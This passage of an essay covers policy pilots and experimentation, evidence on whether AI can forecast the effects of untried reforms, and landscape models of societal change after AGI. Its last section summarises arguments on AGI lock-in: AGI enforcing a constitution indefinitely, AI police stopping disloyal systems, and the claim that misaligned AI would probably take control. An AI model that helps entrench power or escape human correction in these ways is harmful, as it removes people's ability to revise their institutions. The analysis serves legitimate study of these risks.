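The economic agency that oversees many of the trials tells ministries to choose representative places. Yet in more than 80 per cent of the experiments, the test sites were economically better off than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' incentives. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, and ministers' political connections affected which places they chose.

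Officials at the test sites also tried harder than usual. During a trial, local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, especially where politicians had more to gain from promotion. This extra spending did not appear when the policy went nationwide.

The central government did not fully correct for any of this. The clearest evidence comes from chance events during trials. Some local governments received unexpected revenue from land, and others got new leaders with fresh reasons to impress. Neither event improved the policy itself, but policies on trial in these places were significantly more likely to become national. Once adopted nationally, they benefited places resembling the test sites substantially more than others.

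This could lead a government to adopt a harmful policy. Suppose a policy does 3 points of harm in every county, but also 6 points of good in a rich county and 1 point of good in a poor one, and that 30 per cent of counties are rich.

| | Share of rich counties | Average benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, with extra effort worth 1 point | 80% | 6 | +3 |
| National roll-out | 30% | 2.5 | −0.5 |
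| Rich counties only | 100% | 6 | +3 |

The government sees a gain of 3 points in the pilot, extends the policy to every county and makes the average county worse off. Separate pilot results for rich and poor counties would have shown which ones should adopt the policy.

Wang and Yang's findings don't show that China would have done better without pilots. Many scholars think these experiments were critical to the country's economic rise, and a biased trial can still prevent a national disaster. In the published version, Wang and Yang (2025) call the central government "not fully sophisticated" at interpreting the results, a problem it could reduce by changing how it picks and evaluates sites.

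### From Massachusetts to the United States

In federal countries, regions often experiment without instructions from the national government. Massachusetts passed a law in 2006 that required nearly all adults to have health insurance, subsidized it for people on low incomes and set up a marketplace where residents could compare plans. The share of residents without insurance fell from about one in ten to about one in twenty within a few years. Congress used the same main elements in the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

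The national share of people without insurance fell from about 16 per cent in 2010 to about 9 per cent in 2016, when the share was below 3 per cent in Massachusetts but about 17 per cent in Texas. Massachusetts had started with fewer uninsured people than most states, and it already had a fund for their hospital care that it could redirect to subsidies. Political support for the reform was also weaker in Texas. In 2012 the Supreme Court allowed states to refuse the Affordable Care Act's extension of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Texas refused it.

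The policy spread and did much of what its supporters hoped, even though the results in Massachusetts did not predict the results in Texas well. The test site was unusually favourable, as in China, but that may not be typical of American states. Wang and Yang cite work by Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim that found only limited bias towards better-off places among the states that lead in policy innovation.

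A similar problem arose in the United States, where the company Opower sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The economist Hunt Allcott found that the results at the first 10 sites substantially overstated the effect at the next 101, partly because utilities in environmentally minded areas joined first and their customers responded more strongly.

### Four problems with experiments

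The philosophers Jacob Barrett and Allen Buchanan (2023), in *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, argue for social experiments because experiments can reduce uncertainty about how to reach a goal and about which goals are worth reaching. They also identify four problems: experiments may not produce relevant information, people may not undertake the informative ones, people may fail to put the results to good use, and the risks may be unacceptable.

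Even if everyone involved were honest, comparing states can provide too little information to detect a policy's effect. Suppose 25 of the 50 American states adopt a policy that raises some outcome by 3 points, while other causes make the states differ with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the comparison is then 10 × √(2/25), or 2.8 points, almost as large as the effect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test would require about 174 states on each side. Measuring how each state changed over time would help, but interactions between policies make the task harder. Ten yes-or-no policies have 1,024 combinations, so 50 states can test fewer than one in twenty at once.

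Like Karl Popper, Barrett thinks radical experiments are hard to interpret. He adds that a policy tested on a small scale may work differently when a whole country adopts it. A modest change on a large scale may avoid both problems. Badly chosen sites also produce poor information. *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023) considers an experimenter who has to find a site willing to test a risky policy. The willing sites tend to be those that expect to benefit, and this bias can make even a randomized trial less accurate than an ordinary statistical comparison.

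Barrett and Buchanan use "selection bias" differently, to mean people's tendency not to run some informative experiments. One cause is that the experimenter bears the risk of an experiment whose results everyone can use. Suppose each of 50 states has a score of 60. A new policy has a 30 per cent chance of raising a state to 80 and a 70 per cent chance of lowering it to 40, and a state that fails can go back after a year. The first state to try it has an expected loss of 8 points in the first year. If the policy works equally well elsewhere, the other 49 states have a total expected gain of 49 × 20 × 0.3, or 294 points, in every later year, so each state would rather another went first. Popper and Hänni make the same argument about testing moral beliefs, which they call a public good that society should subsidize.

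Governments that run good experiments may still ignore the results. Underhill, in *Broken Experimentation, Sham Evidence-Based Policy*, attributes the limits of evidence-based policy-making to bounded rationality, the limited capacity and objectivity of science, and the limited authority that people want to give experts. Barrett argues that politicians exaggerate the likely benefits of a reform to get it passed, which gives them a reason to prevent anyone from measuring the results. China tends to let failed pilots fade away unrecorded, so other countries and later officials can't learn from them.

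The risk is most serious when the damage spreads beyond the test site or outlasts the trial. A region that deregulates its banks may cause losses in regions that never agreed to the experiment. Splitting a country into many test sites limits harm only when the harm stays inside the site where it starts.

Barrett and Buchanan argue that injustice can worsen all four problems. Officials hear less about harm to people who have no political voice, and powerful groups can block trials that threaten them, bury unwelcome results, or move the danger onto others. In severely unjust societies, experiments might even make things worse. Barrett and Buchanan advise such societies to expect less from experiments, not to give them up, and to reform the conditions in which they take place, starting with the injustices that make them less useful.

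This answer is partly circular, because a society has to reduce injustice before it can rely on experiments, but it wanted the experiments partly to learn how to reduce injustice. The problem is less serious if some remedies need little testing. A country can publish the results of its pilots, or let the residents of test sites sue for damages, without knowing what an ideal society looks like.

### Institutions that make improvement easier

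Barrett develops this thought into an alternative to ideal theory. He thinks a society should sometimes give up an improvement now, as in the Choice, but in order to become more progressive. An arrangement is more progressive if it makes further improvements more likely or quicker, whatever those improvements turn out to be.

Barrett calls an arrangement progressive if it lets people try many promising reforms, helps them learn from the results, and selects among the reforms by keeping the successes and removing the failures. Selection usually requires that reforms be reversible. The policy that each of the 50 states might try shows how much this matters. A state that does nothing totals 600 points over ten years.

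| If the policy fails, the state | Expected total over ten years | Years before trying it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Goes back after one year | 646 | 3 |
| Goes back after five years | 590 | 12 |
| Can never go back | 520 | Never |

The chance of success is 30 per cent in every row. A state that measures results quickly and can repeal its laws should try the policy, and one that is slow to notice failure should try it only if it looks at least 12 years ahead. A country with better monitoring can therefore justify bolder experiments. This calculation leaves out what other states learn from a failure, and including it would make trying more worthwhile.

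Reversibility isn't always good, however. Barrett wants reforms to be stable for as long as they succeed, and few people would want a country to reconsider every year whether to allow slavery. But it is difficult to make good arrangements hard to undo without also protecting bad ones, since any interest group that benefits from a law will call it a success.

Barrett describes two ways to organize social experiments. In experimental democracy, which Dewey and Karl Popper defended, citizens debate and vote on reforms, monitor the effects, and vote again on whether to keep the reforms. In a polycentric system, which the Ostroms and Gaus favour, different regions or social groups try different rules at the same time and watch one another. Barrett thinks the two differ mostly in emphasis. Defenders of experimental democracy accept some local variation, and polycentrists accept that somebody has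 to oversee the system, spread information and limit the harm regions do to one another.

The network studies suggest that a polycentric system works best if its members don't copy each other's successes too quickly. A single democratic government, by contrast, can try only one version of a national policy at a time, so it has to compare this year with last year and guess what else has changed.

One objection is that if we can't identify the ideal society, we can't identify the ideally progressive one either. Barrett replies that we don't need to, because we can look for particular obstacles to learning, such as politicians who block monitoring or officials who listen mainly to the rich, and remove them one at a time. Such a step is less likely to lead away from the goal than a step towards an ideal, because a society that learns more easily can also correct its mistakes more easily.

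The reply is convincing for changes such as independent audits or public records of failed trials. It is weaker for large constitutional changes, which interact with other institutions like any other reform. An independent audit office might improve learning in one country and be used against the opposition in another. Barrett notes that an unpopular reform can damage the public trust on which later experiments depend.

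Barrett's argument also assumes that the world is complex but not chaotic. If every small change had unpredictable effects everywhere, nobody could learn from an experiment, because the lesson would be out of date as soon as another law changed. He cites the relative stability of societies and their history of successful reform as evidence that the effects of institutions are independent enough, at least in the short run, for people to learn from experiments.

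### Who pays when an experiment goes wrong?

Mill's experimenters mostly bear the consequences of their own mistakes, but in a policy experiment one group often decides and another lives with the result. Barrett rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who haven't accepted them, and experiments whose burdens systematically fall on groups that are already disadvantaged.

Hoffmann argues that this is a real danger in research on poverty. Many of the social experiments in former colonies that Hoffmann reviewed had serious problems with informed consent, and their design often made consent hard to obtain. Hoffmann argues that experimenting on vulnerable people without their agreement violates their personhood and makes unintended harm more likely.

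Consent is harder to define for laws than for medical trials. Residents can't opt out of a new tax or policing policy except by moving away, and a local majority may accept a trial whose burden falls on a minority. Nozick's communities avoid some of these problems because people choose to join them, but children who grow up there don't make that choice.

Fairness can also conflict with the need for good information. MacKay, in *Fair Subject Selection in Clinical and Social Scientific Research*, separates four demands: include people fairly, share burdens fairly, give people a fair opportunity to benefit, and distribute risks to third parties fairly. Pilots in China's richer areas do badly on inclusion and, if the policy is good, on opportunity. But if the policy is dangerous, these pilots place the burden on the people most able to bear it. Choosing representative sites would improve the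 evidence but expose more poor communities to policies that fail.

Popper and Hänni want society to punish moral pioneers lightly, even for large mistakes, in new fields such as gene editing and artificial intelligence. They accept some "local immorality" from such experiments, because a person who tests whether an act is wrong may find that it is. Their argument gives society a reason to encourage the pioneers, but if everyone benefits from the lessons, society should also compensate the people harmed.

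Protecting disadvantaged groups from every burden could also prolong the injustice they suffer. Fuerstein cites the school desegregation that followed the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which met massive opposition that declined only gradually as people lived with the change. The Black pupils who first entered white schools bore much of the burden, and some had to walk past hostile crowds. But segregation was already harming them, and Black families had gone to court to end it. A rule about who may bear the burdens of an experiment must therefore also account for the harm done by the existing arrangement, and give special weight to whether the people most at risk want the trial.

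## Can AI predict how an untried society would work?

A government that could simulate a reform accurately could find its faults without making anyone live under it. It could also examine arrangements that nobody has tried, which would loosen the Neighborhood Constraint, Gaus's claim that we can judge reliably only social worlds similar to our own. To help with this, AI would have to propose arrangements, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. The evidence on AI's ability varies widely across these tasks.

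### Searching with and without a checker

In 2026 AI systems solved many famous problems in mathematics. Proof checkers, which are programs that verify every logical step, confirmed many of the results. A system with a checker can be useful even if it is wrong nearly all the time. If one attempt in 10,000 is a valid proof, the checker rejects the other 9,999, which harm nobody.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two AI systems that discover algorithms, both use a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator to score each version (*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, 2026). FunSearch used this method to beat the best known solutions to several mathematical problems.

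Even AI systems that do machine learning research mostly avoid predicting which ideas will work. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), most of them test every idea and keep the ones that succeed, and some developers avoid using a model's judgment because it is often unreliable.

No government can try every possible society. Page's oracle is a device that reports how good a proposed solution is, but none exists for societies. The only full test of a society is to live in it, which takes years. A simulation could take the oracle's place, but the search would then find peaks in the simulation's landscape, which helps only if they are also peaks in the real one.

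### Forecasting the effects of a reform

The best evidence comes from forecasts of results that were not yet public. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six AI models the plans that economists had registered before running experiments, nearly all of them randomized trials. The models predicted the size of each effect without internet access. Vivalt compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended, for 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

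The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on the 862 effects it could be tested on. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Each model also gave a range meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the result, and for five of the six models the range contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

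These are strong results for reforms close to the present, but each experiment changed one thing in an existing society, and most of the effects were small. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was nearly half lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Vivalt notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. All but two of the collected studies were randomized trials. Those two, on school phone bans and on limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, are the closest to the kind of policy that a whole region adopts.

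In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, but it consistently overestimated the size of the effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78 per cent of published field experiments, but did worse on studies of gender and studies conducted outside the West.

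*The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects, meaning what each change does on average, but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Missing interactions can make a rugged landscape look smooth. In the town with two roads, a forecaster who missed the interaction would predict a score of 80 for closing both, when the true score is 30. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may do much better, so this is one of the first tests researchers should repeat.

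AI has also improved at forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models have kept improving. Even if AI models have reached parity, their forecasts would not extend far enough ahead to assess most ideals for society, since Barrett reports that the best human forecasters do little better than chance when predicting much more than ten years ahead.

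### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Another approach is to build a population of simulated people and watch how they behave under new rules. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that simulated a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. The approach is appealing because simulated people can live under rules that no country has adopted, which would remove the need for data from a similar society.

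The best-known early attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and a language model then predicted each person's answers to survey questions. In the first version, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 2026 revision uses a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds measures of eight ways simulations can misrepresent a group as a whole.

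| | Simulation told only age, sex and similar facts | Simulation given interviews and surveys | The people themselves, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Average error in economic games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The simulations became much better at reproducing opinions, but no better at predicting what people did with real money. In the games, participants decided how much to share, trust or contribute, and predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28. The simulated people were more calculating about money than the real people were, and more information about each person did not change this. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of experiments, by a median factor of 4.9 even with the interviews and surveys. The games matter more than the surveys for designing institutions,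 because new rules work by changing what people gain or lose from their choices.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulations of individuals, or "digital twins", on new questions. It gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared the model's answers with the person's on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.20. The twins were 74.8 per cent accurate, but a model given no information about the person was 73.4 per cent accurate. The twins predicted the group's average answer about as accurately as a poll of ten people.

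A simulation can also look realistic and still be wrong about what a policy would change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests three language models against an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw messages about climate change. It measures how closely the models reproduced people's answers and, separately, how accurately they estimated the effect of each message.

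The models reproduced the answers nearly as well as simple statistical methods trained on real responses. But their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, twice the error of those methods. Across countries, the realism of the answers and the accuracy of the estimated effects had a correlation of 0.10. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. For one model, the error in predicting how much people would actually do for the environment rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

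One cause of the errors is that the simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. Belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulated data, depending on the prompt. Li and Ji used small models that are now old, so the errors of current models may differ in size. Their warning about testing still applies, because a government that simulates an untried policy can check the simulation only against the present.

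Part of the problem may be how companies train their models. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a finding by Binz and colleagues that models trained only to predict text predicted people's choices better than the versions later trained to be useful assistants.

A simulation can also be accurate about groups but not individuals, or the reverse. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated players reproduced how much groups cooperate but not how individuals decide whether to cooperate. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) describes the opposite failure during disruptions such as heatwaves, when each agent may behave plausibly but the population does not. A simulation that matches group behavior for the wrong reasons is risky for reformers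 because it may not stay accurate when the rules change.

### Institutions designed by AI

AI systems were proposing institutions before the current language models existed. In "The AI Economist" (2022), Zheng and colleagues trained simulated workers together with a planner that set their taxes. The same year, Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to find a money-sharing rule that would win the most votes from players.

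In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a planner hands out resources from a common pool to four players, who each decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, but if they keep too much the pool runs out. The researchers recorded several hundred games between people, trained neural networks to imitate the players, and then trained an AI planner to maximize the imitators' total earnings. They then tested the planner and three simpler rules on 160 groups of real people.

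| Sharing rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional to what each player returned | 60% | 0% |
| AI planner | 65% | About 36% |

Players under the AI planner earned about 150 per cent more than under the best of the other rules, and more equally than under the proportional rule. The planner cut off players who returned too little, but usually let them back in soon. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that worked similarly and that they could explain to players, who liked it better.

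This is good evidence that AI can design a rule that works on people who have never seen it. The imitators had learned only from mixtures of the equal and proportional rules, yet they predicted how people would respond to a different rule. The change was small, though, since the game and the options open to players stayed the same. The researchers could also test the rule by recruiting more people and playing again.

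Most later proposals have been tested only on simulated people. In *Healthcare Mechanisms*, a language model writes hospital policies as short programs, which are scored in a simulated hospital whose doctors and managers try to exploit them. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) describes a search for rules about how members of a group should share discoveries. Each of the five runs found a rule that beat the best standard one, by 33 per cent on average. The five rules were quite different from one another, which fits Chen and Tang's result that a rugged landscape can have many excellent points far apart.

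*Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested how much the rules matter in such simulations. Changing only the rules altered the outcomes about as much as large differences between families of AI models did. So simulated societies respond to their institutions, as they must to be useful. But a planner comparing two simulated institutions may get a different answer with another company's model, unless the planner has first checked both models against real people.

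### Why errors should grow with distance

A language model learns about societies from records of real ones. If a country considers a small change, the records usually contain something similar. If the country considers changing ten institutions at once, the model has to combine what it knows about each one, but the outcome depends on interactions that no record describes.

The records also describe how people behaved under the rules of their time. The economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern found under one policy may disappear under another, because people adjust to the new policy. For example, in *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulation in which AI sets income taxes, changing the tax rates changes how strongly people react to taxes, so the AI has to calculate the best rate again.

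Under a flat tax, the rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* measures how strongly people's reported income falls when they keep less of it. Suppose data from existing tax rates suggest that *e* is 0.25, so the revenue-maximising rate appears to be 80 per cent. If people find new ways to avoid tax at such a high rate, *e* might rise to 0.5, and the revenue-maximising rate would be 67 per cent. We could not predict this change from data about the old rates, however much we had.

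Standard checks may not reveal these failures. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that predictions of behaviour based on language models could pass such checks and still fail badly under new experimental conditions, sometimes pointing in the wrong direction.

Searching for the best society makes forecast errors a bigger problem, because the search picks out forecasts that are too high. Suppose an AI system proposes 500 societies similar to existing ones and 500 very different ones. In both groups, the true scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 for the similar societies and 10 for the very different ones.

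| Group | Average forecast for the one that looks best | Average true score of that society |
|---|---|---|
| 500 similar societies | 66 | 64 |
| 500 distant societies | 84 | 57 |

The system would almost always recommend a distant society, although the similar society with the highest forecast is usually better. Proposing more societies would widen the gap between the forecast and the truth. With accurate estimates of its own errors, the system could correct for this by moving each forecast towards the average, which would lower the distant society's 84 to 57 and the similar one's 66 only to 64. Vivalt's finding that current models' uncertainty estimates are fairly accurate therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the forecasts, but nobody has measured the errors for distant societies.

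However, there is some evidence that a model can predict behaviour in settings nobody has tried if it captures the causes of that behaviour. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) built simulated players from theories of how people reason and from data on a few games. They then defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as an ordinary language model did, and they also beat the standard predictions of game theory. But the new games were all variations on one kind of short strategic game, and Manning and Horton stress that no statistical method can guarantee accuracy in arbitrary new environments.

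AI may also be able to make reliable predictions about a wider range of societies than any person can, because a model can draw on records of thousands of towns, laws and communities, most of which no single expert has read about. If people can learn from every society they have observed, AI could predict how an arrangement would work when it is similar to any recorded society, though not when it is very different from all of them.

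### Who judges the result?

Even a perfect forecast would not determine how to score the outcomes. Koster and colleagues' planner maximized total earnings, and their earlier system maximized votes, because the researchers chose those goals. Better forecasts would also not settle how much weight the town council should give to green space.

AI could instead try to work out what people would choose. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate for absent people, who can inspect and correct what their representatives said. Current evidence suggests that such correction is necessary. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, found that language models reproduced some stages of people's moral reasoning but differed systematically from people on the decisions with serious consequences.

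These methods also capture the standards people hold today. Citizens of a very different society might judge it by other standards, and a model trained on present opinions has no data on those. Choosing between these sets of standards is a moral question, so better forecasting cannot settle it. AI can still help by separating disagreements about forecasts from disagreements about how much weight to give different values.

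### What would show that AI can see further?

The clearest test would be blind forecasts of real policy pilots that change several institutions at once. Vivalt's method already covers single changes, and Manning and Horton's use of a fixed family of games suggests how to extend it. Researchers could choose ten local rules, each of which a community can adopt or leave out, and draw combinations at random from the 1,024 possibilities. Before any pilot began, AI models and human experts would record a forecast and an expected range for each result. For comparison, the researchers would also make a simple forecast by adding up each rule's separate effect.

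The researchers would then compare the errors for communities that changed one rule, two rules, and so on. If AI can predict beyond the neighbourhood, its lead over the simple forecast should grow as more rules change together, because interactions then matter more. If the lead disappears after two or three changes, or the results keep falling outside the predicted ranges, the Neighborhood Constraint applies to AI too.

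A few researchers have begun to test simulations in this way on a smaller scale. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares an intervention's simulated effect with the result of a field experiment on people. For most earlier simulations of social media, researchers checked only whether the platform looked realistic.

With equal groups, detecting an interaction takes four times as many communities as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the effect is 3 points and communities differ with a standard deviation of 10, that is about 1,400 communities instead of 350. Testing would therefore have to start in online communities and games, the settings least like a country. Real pilots also need willing participants, which limits how strange the arrangements can be.

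Forecasts can be useful long before they pass such a test. Vivalt suggests concentrating research on topics where the AI forecasts are uncertain and an answer could change a policy. A government could choose its pilots in the same way, using AI to generate thousands of proposals, discarding those that the models forecast with high confidence will fail, and piloting some of those for which the models' forecasts differ. The pilots would test the proposals, but far more slowly than a proof checker checks a proof.

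## What do the models imply for steering civilization after AGI?

Nobody built the landscape models with AGI in mind. Gaus died in 2020, and the scientists whose tools he borrowed were studying genes, species and firms. But the models have only a few settings, such as how many features a society can change at once and how fast the landscape shifts, and AGI would probably change most of them. We can change these settings in the models and see how the earlier results change. The conclusions are inferences from the models rather than findings about AGI, and they depend on the models' assumptions.

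### Bigger steps on faster ground

A society gets stuck on a local peak when it can't change enough features together. In Page's example with twenty domains, reformers who had to change four domains at once had 77,520 alternatives to compare. No parliament could compare that many, but AGI systems might. They could also make the changes together. The twenty offices in a ring kept their old file format because no office gained by switching alone, but one AGI system that ran all twenty could switch them overnight. A society that can make such changes faces fewer local peaks, so "just go up" works better and it needs a distant ideal less.

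But larger steps also lead to less familiar societies, and it is still unclear how well AI can predict life in them. If the power to act grows faster than the ability to forecast, the main result will be larger mistakes.

AGI would also speed up change. The philosopher William MacAskill expects it to set off explosive technological development, taking society through many new technologies within years or decades. He argues this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Faster change helps reformers if it gets them to the ideal sooner, and hurts them if the landscape changes before they get there.

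The market socialist's gamble shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that reaching the ideal takes 20 years and that each year new numbers replace 2 per cent of the entries in the table that sets the heights. If the landscape changes ten times faster, about 18 per cent of the entries change in a single year, as many as previously changed in ten.

| | Years to reach the ideal | Entries replaced each year | Chance of success needed |
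|---|---|---|---|
| Without AGI | 20 | 2% | 0.50 |
| Reform ten times faster | 2 | 2% | 0.35 |
| Reform and ground both ten times faster | 2 | 18% | 0.50 |
| Ground ten times faster, reform five times faster | 4 | 18% | 0.75 |
| Ground ten times faster, reform no faster | 20 | 18% | No chance is high enough |

If reform and the landscape both speed up tenfold, the required chance stays the same, because the landscape moves just as far during the journey as before. AGI strengthens the case for a distant ideal only if reform speeds up more than the landscape does. It seems more likely that the landscape will speed up more. AI might bring ten years' worth of new technology in one, but children will still take eighteen years to grow up, and people will still need time to find out how they like a new law. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill also worries that governments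 will be slow to use AI advice because of distrust, bureaucratic restrictions and the normal lag in adopting new technology.

The calculation treats change as random, which may be wrong after AGI. A society that could foresee inventions or delay some of them would have a more accurate map than the table suggests.

### One adviser for everybody

How well a civilization searches also depends on how many different places people explore. Suppose, as before, that 20 provinces each have a 10 per cent chance of finding the highest peak on their own, and that an AI adviser raises that chance to 30 per cent. If every province consults the same adviser and gets the same plan, the country makes only one attempt, with a 30 per cent chance of success. If the provinces search independently without the adviser, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent.

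| Who searches | Independent attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 provinces without AI | 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 20 provinces with one shared adviser | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 20 provinces with five different advisers | 5 | 30% | 83% |
| 20 provinces with an adviser each | 20 | 30% | 99.9% |

Each province does better with the shared adviser, but the country does much worse at finding the summit. This result assumes that the adviser always gives the same answer, which is too pessimistic. Officials could ask it for twenty different plans, and it might spread the provinces over the landscape more efficiently than they would on their own. But all twenty plans would still share its blind spots. Advisers from several companies should have fewer of them in common, since simulated societies can turn out quite differently when researchers switch to another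 family of AI models.

Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, gives a reason to preserve rival moral views even when one of them seems best. Which rule is best depends partly on conditions such as technology and family life, so a society where everyone adopts today's best rule and forgets the others may do very well only until conditions change. His example is sexual morality. Before effective contraception and antibiotics, strict rules may have served important goals, though they restricted freedom. Nineteenth-century dissidents had already developed and defended a freer alternative, so many societies could adjust quickly once medicine improved and women had more economic opportunities. Gaus suggests that societies with more uniform views, perhaps some Catholic ones, suffered untreated disease and social disruption as a result.

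He adds that diversity requires views that are far apart, so many small differences don't amount to it. By that standard, a billion AI assistants with slightly different personalities would be a poor substitute for a few that reason in very different ways.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers the opposite possibility, that people who rely on superintelligent advisers with different training could drift much further apart than people are now. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres, but not after 100 miles. On Gaus's account, groups that are too far apart can't use one another's discoveries, so this drift would also weaken the search. Both problems could occur together if the advisers made the same forecasting errors while their users' values diverged.

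### Losing the way down

The biggest change after AGI is the power to make a society's position on the landscape permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, on which MacAskill builds. They define lock-in as happening when the long-run outcome for some feature of civilization goes from notably uncertain to much less so, because only a much smaller set of outcomes still has a real chance.

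Forethought illustrates the argument with a power that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The army and police are AI systems and robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. The power stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster destroys them all. If the working copies might have drifted from their purpose as they learned, the power reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

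Finnveden and his coauthors argue that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this is feasible. The argument assumes that people learn to give AGI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If people keep building stronger AI without learning how, Finnveden and his coauthors expect that AI systems with the wrong goals will probably end up in control.

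In a landscape model, lock-in means a society can no longer make changes that lower its score. If the fishing village changes one rule at a time, it can get from 60 to 90 only by first falling to 55. A real village might do that because a reckless council ignored the forecasts, or because a bad year changed people's minds. If an AGI enforced the present rules, the village would stay at 60 permanently.

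An AGI that enforced the village's goal instead of its rules would do better, because it could adopt all three rules at once and jump to 90. But nobody could then correct the goal. In the town with two roads, closing River Road was best until the council gave trade more weight, which made closing High Street better. An AGI already enforcing the original weights would keep River Road closed however the citizens' views changed. MacAskill cares more about which values persist than about which ruler or regime does, and this example supports that emphasis.

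Sceptics object that civilization has always been changing, so the effects of anything we do now will fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly until it settles into a slot, and that AGI could remove the main sources of change.

| How societies have left a peak | What could prevent it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Rulers die and successors disagree with them | Digital minds, or an end to ageing |
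| Children reject their parents' values | The power to design the values of new beings |
| People change their minds | The power to make one's own beliefs unshakeable |
| Inventions upset the existing order | A point at which nothing important remains to discover |
| Rival countries compete or invade | A single world power, or defences that nobody can overcome |

The preventive measures could be gentler than a police state. A dictator who could design citizens to approve of the regime would not need to spy on them. Progress could also end without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents could end it just by passing on their values perfectly.

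MacAskill also describes a "lock-in escape velocity", where a government that can secure ten years in power may use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more. Such a government has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough from one period to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10 per cent in the first ten years and each period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent, and the chance of lasting longer keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each period, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent.

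Rulers therefore don't need perfect control at the start, as long as the risks to their control keep shrinking fast enough. This assumption is the weakest point in the argument, because rivals would also have AGI and a regime's own systems could turn against it. MacAskill thinks the risks could shrink, and he expects the events of this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be. He thinks most of that reduction would come from events other than extinction or AI takeover.

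### How narrow is the target?

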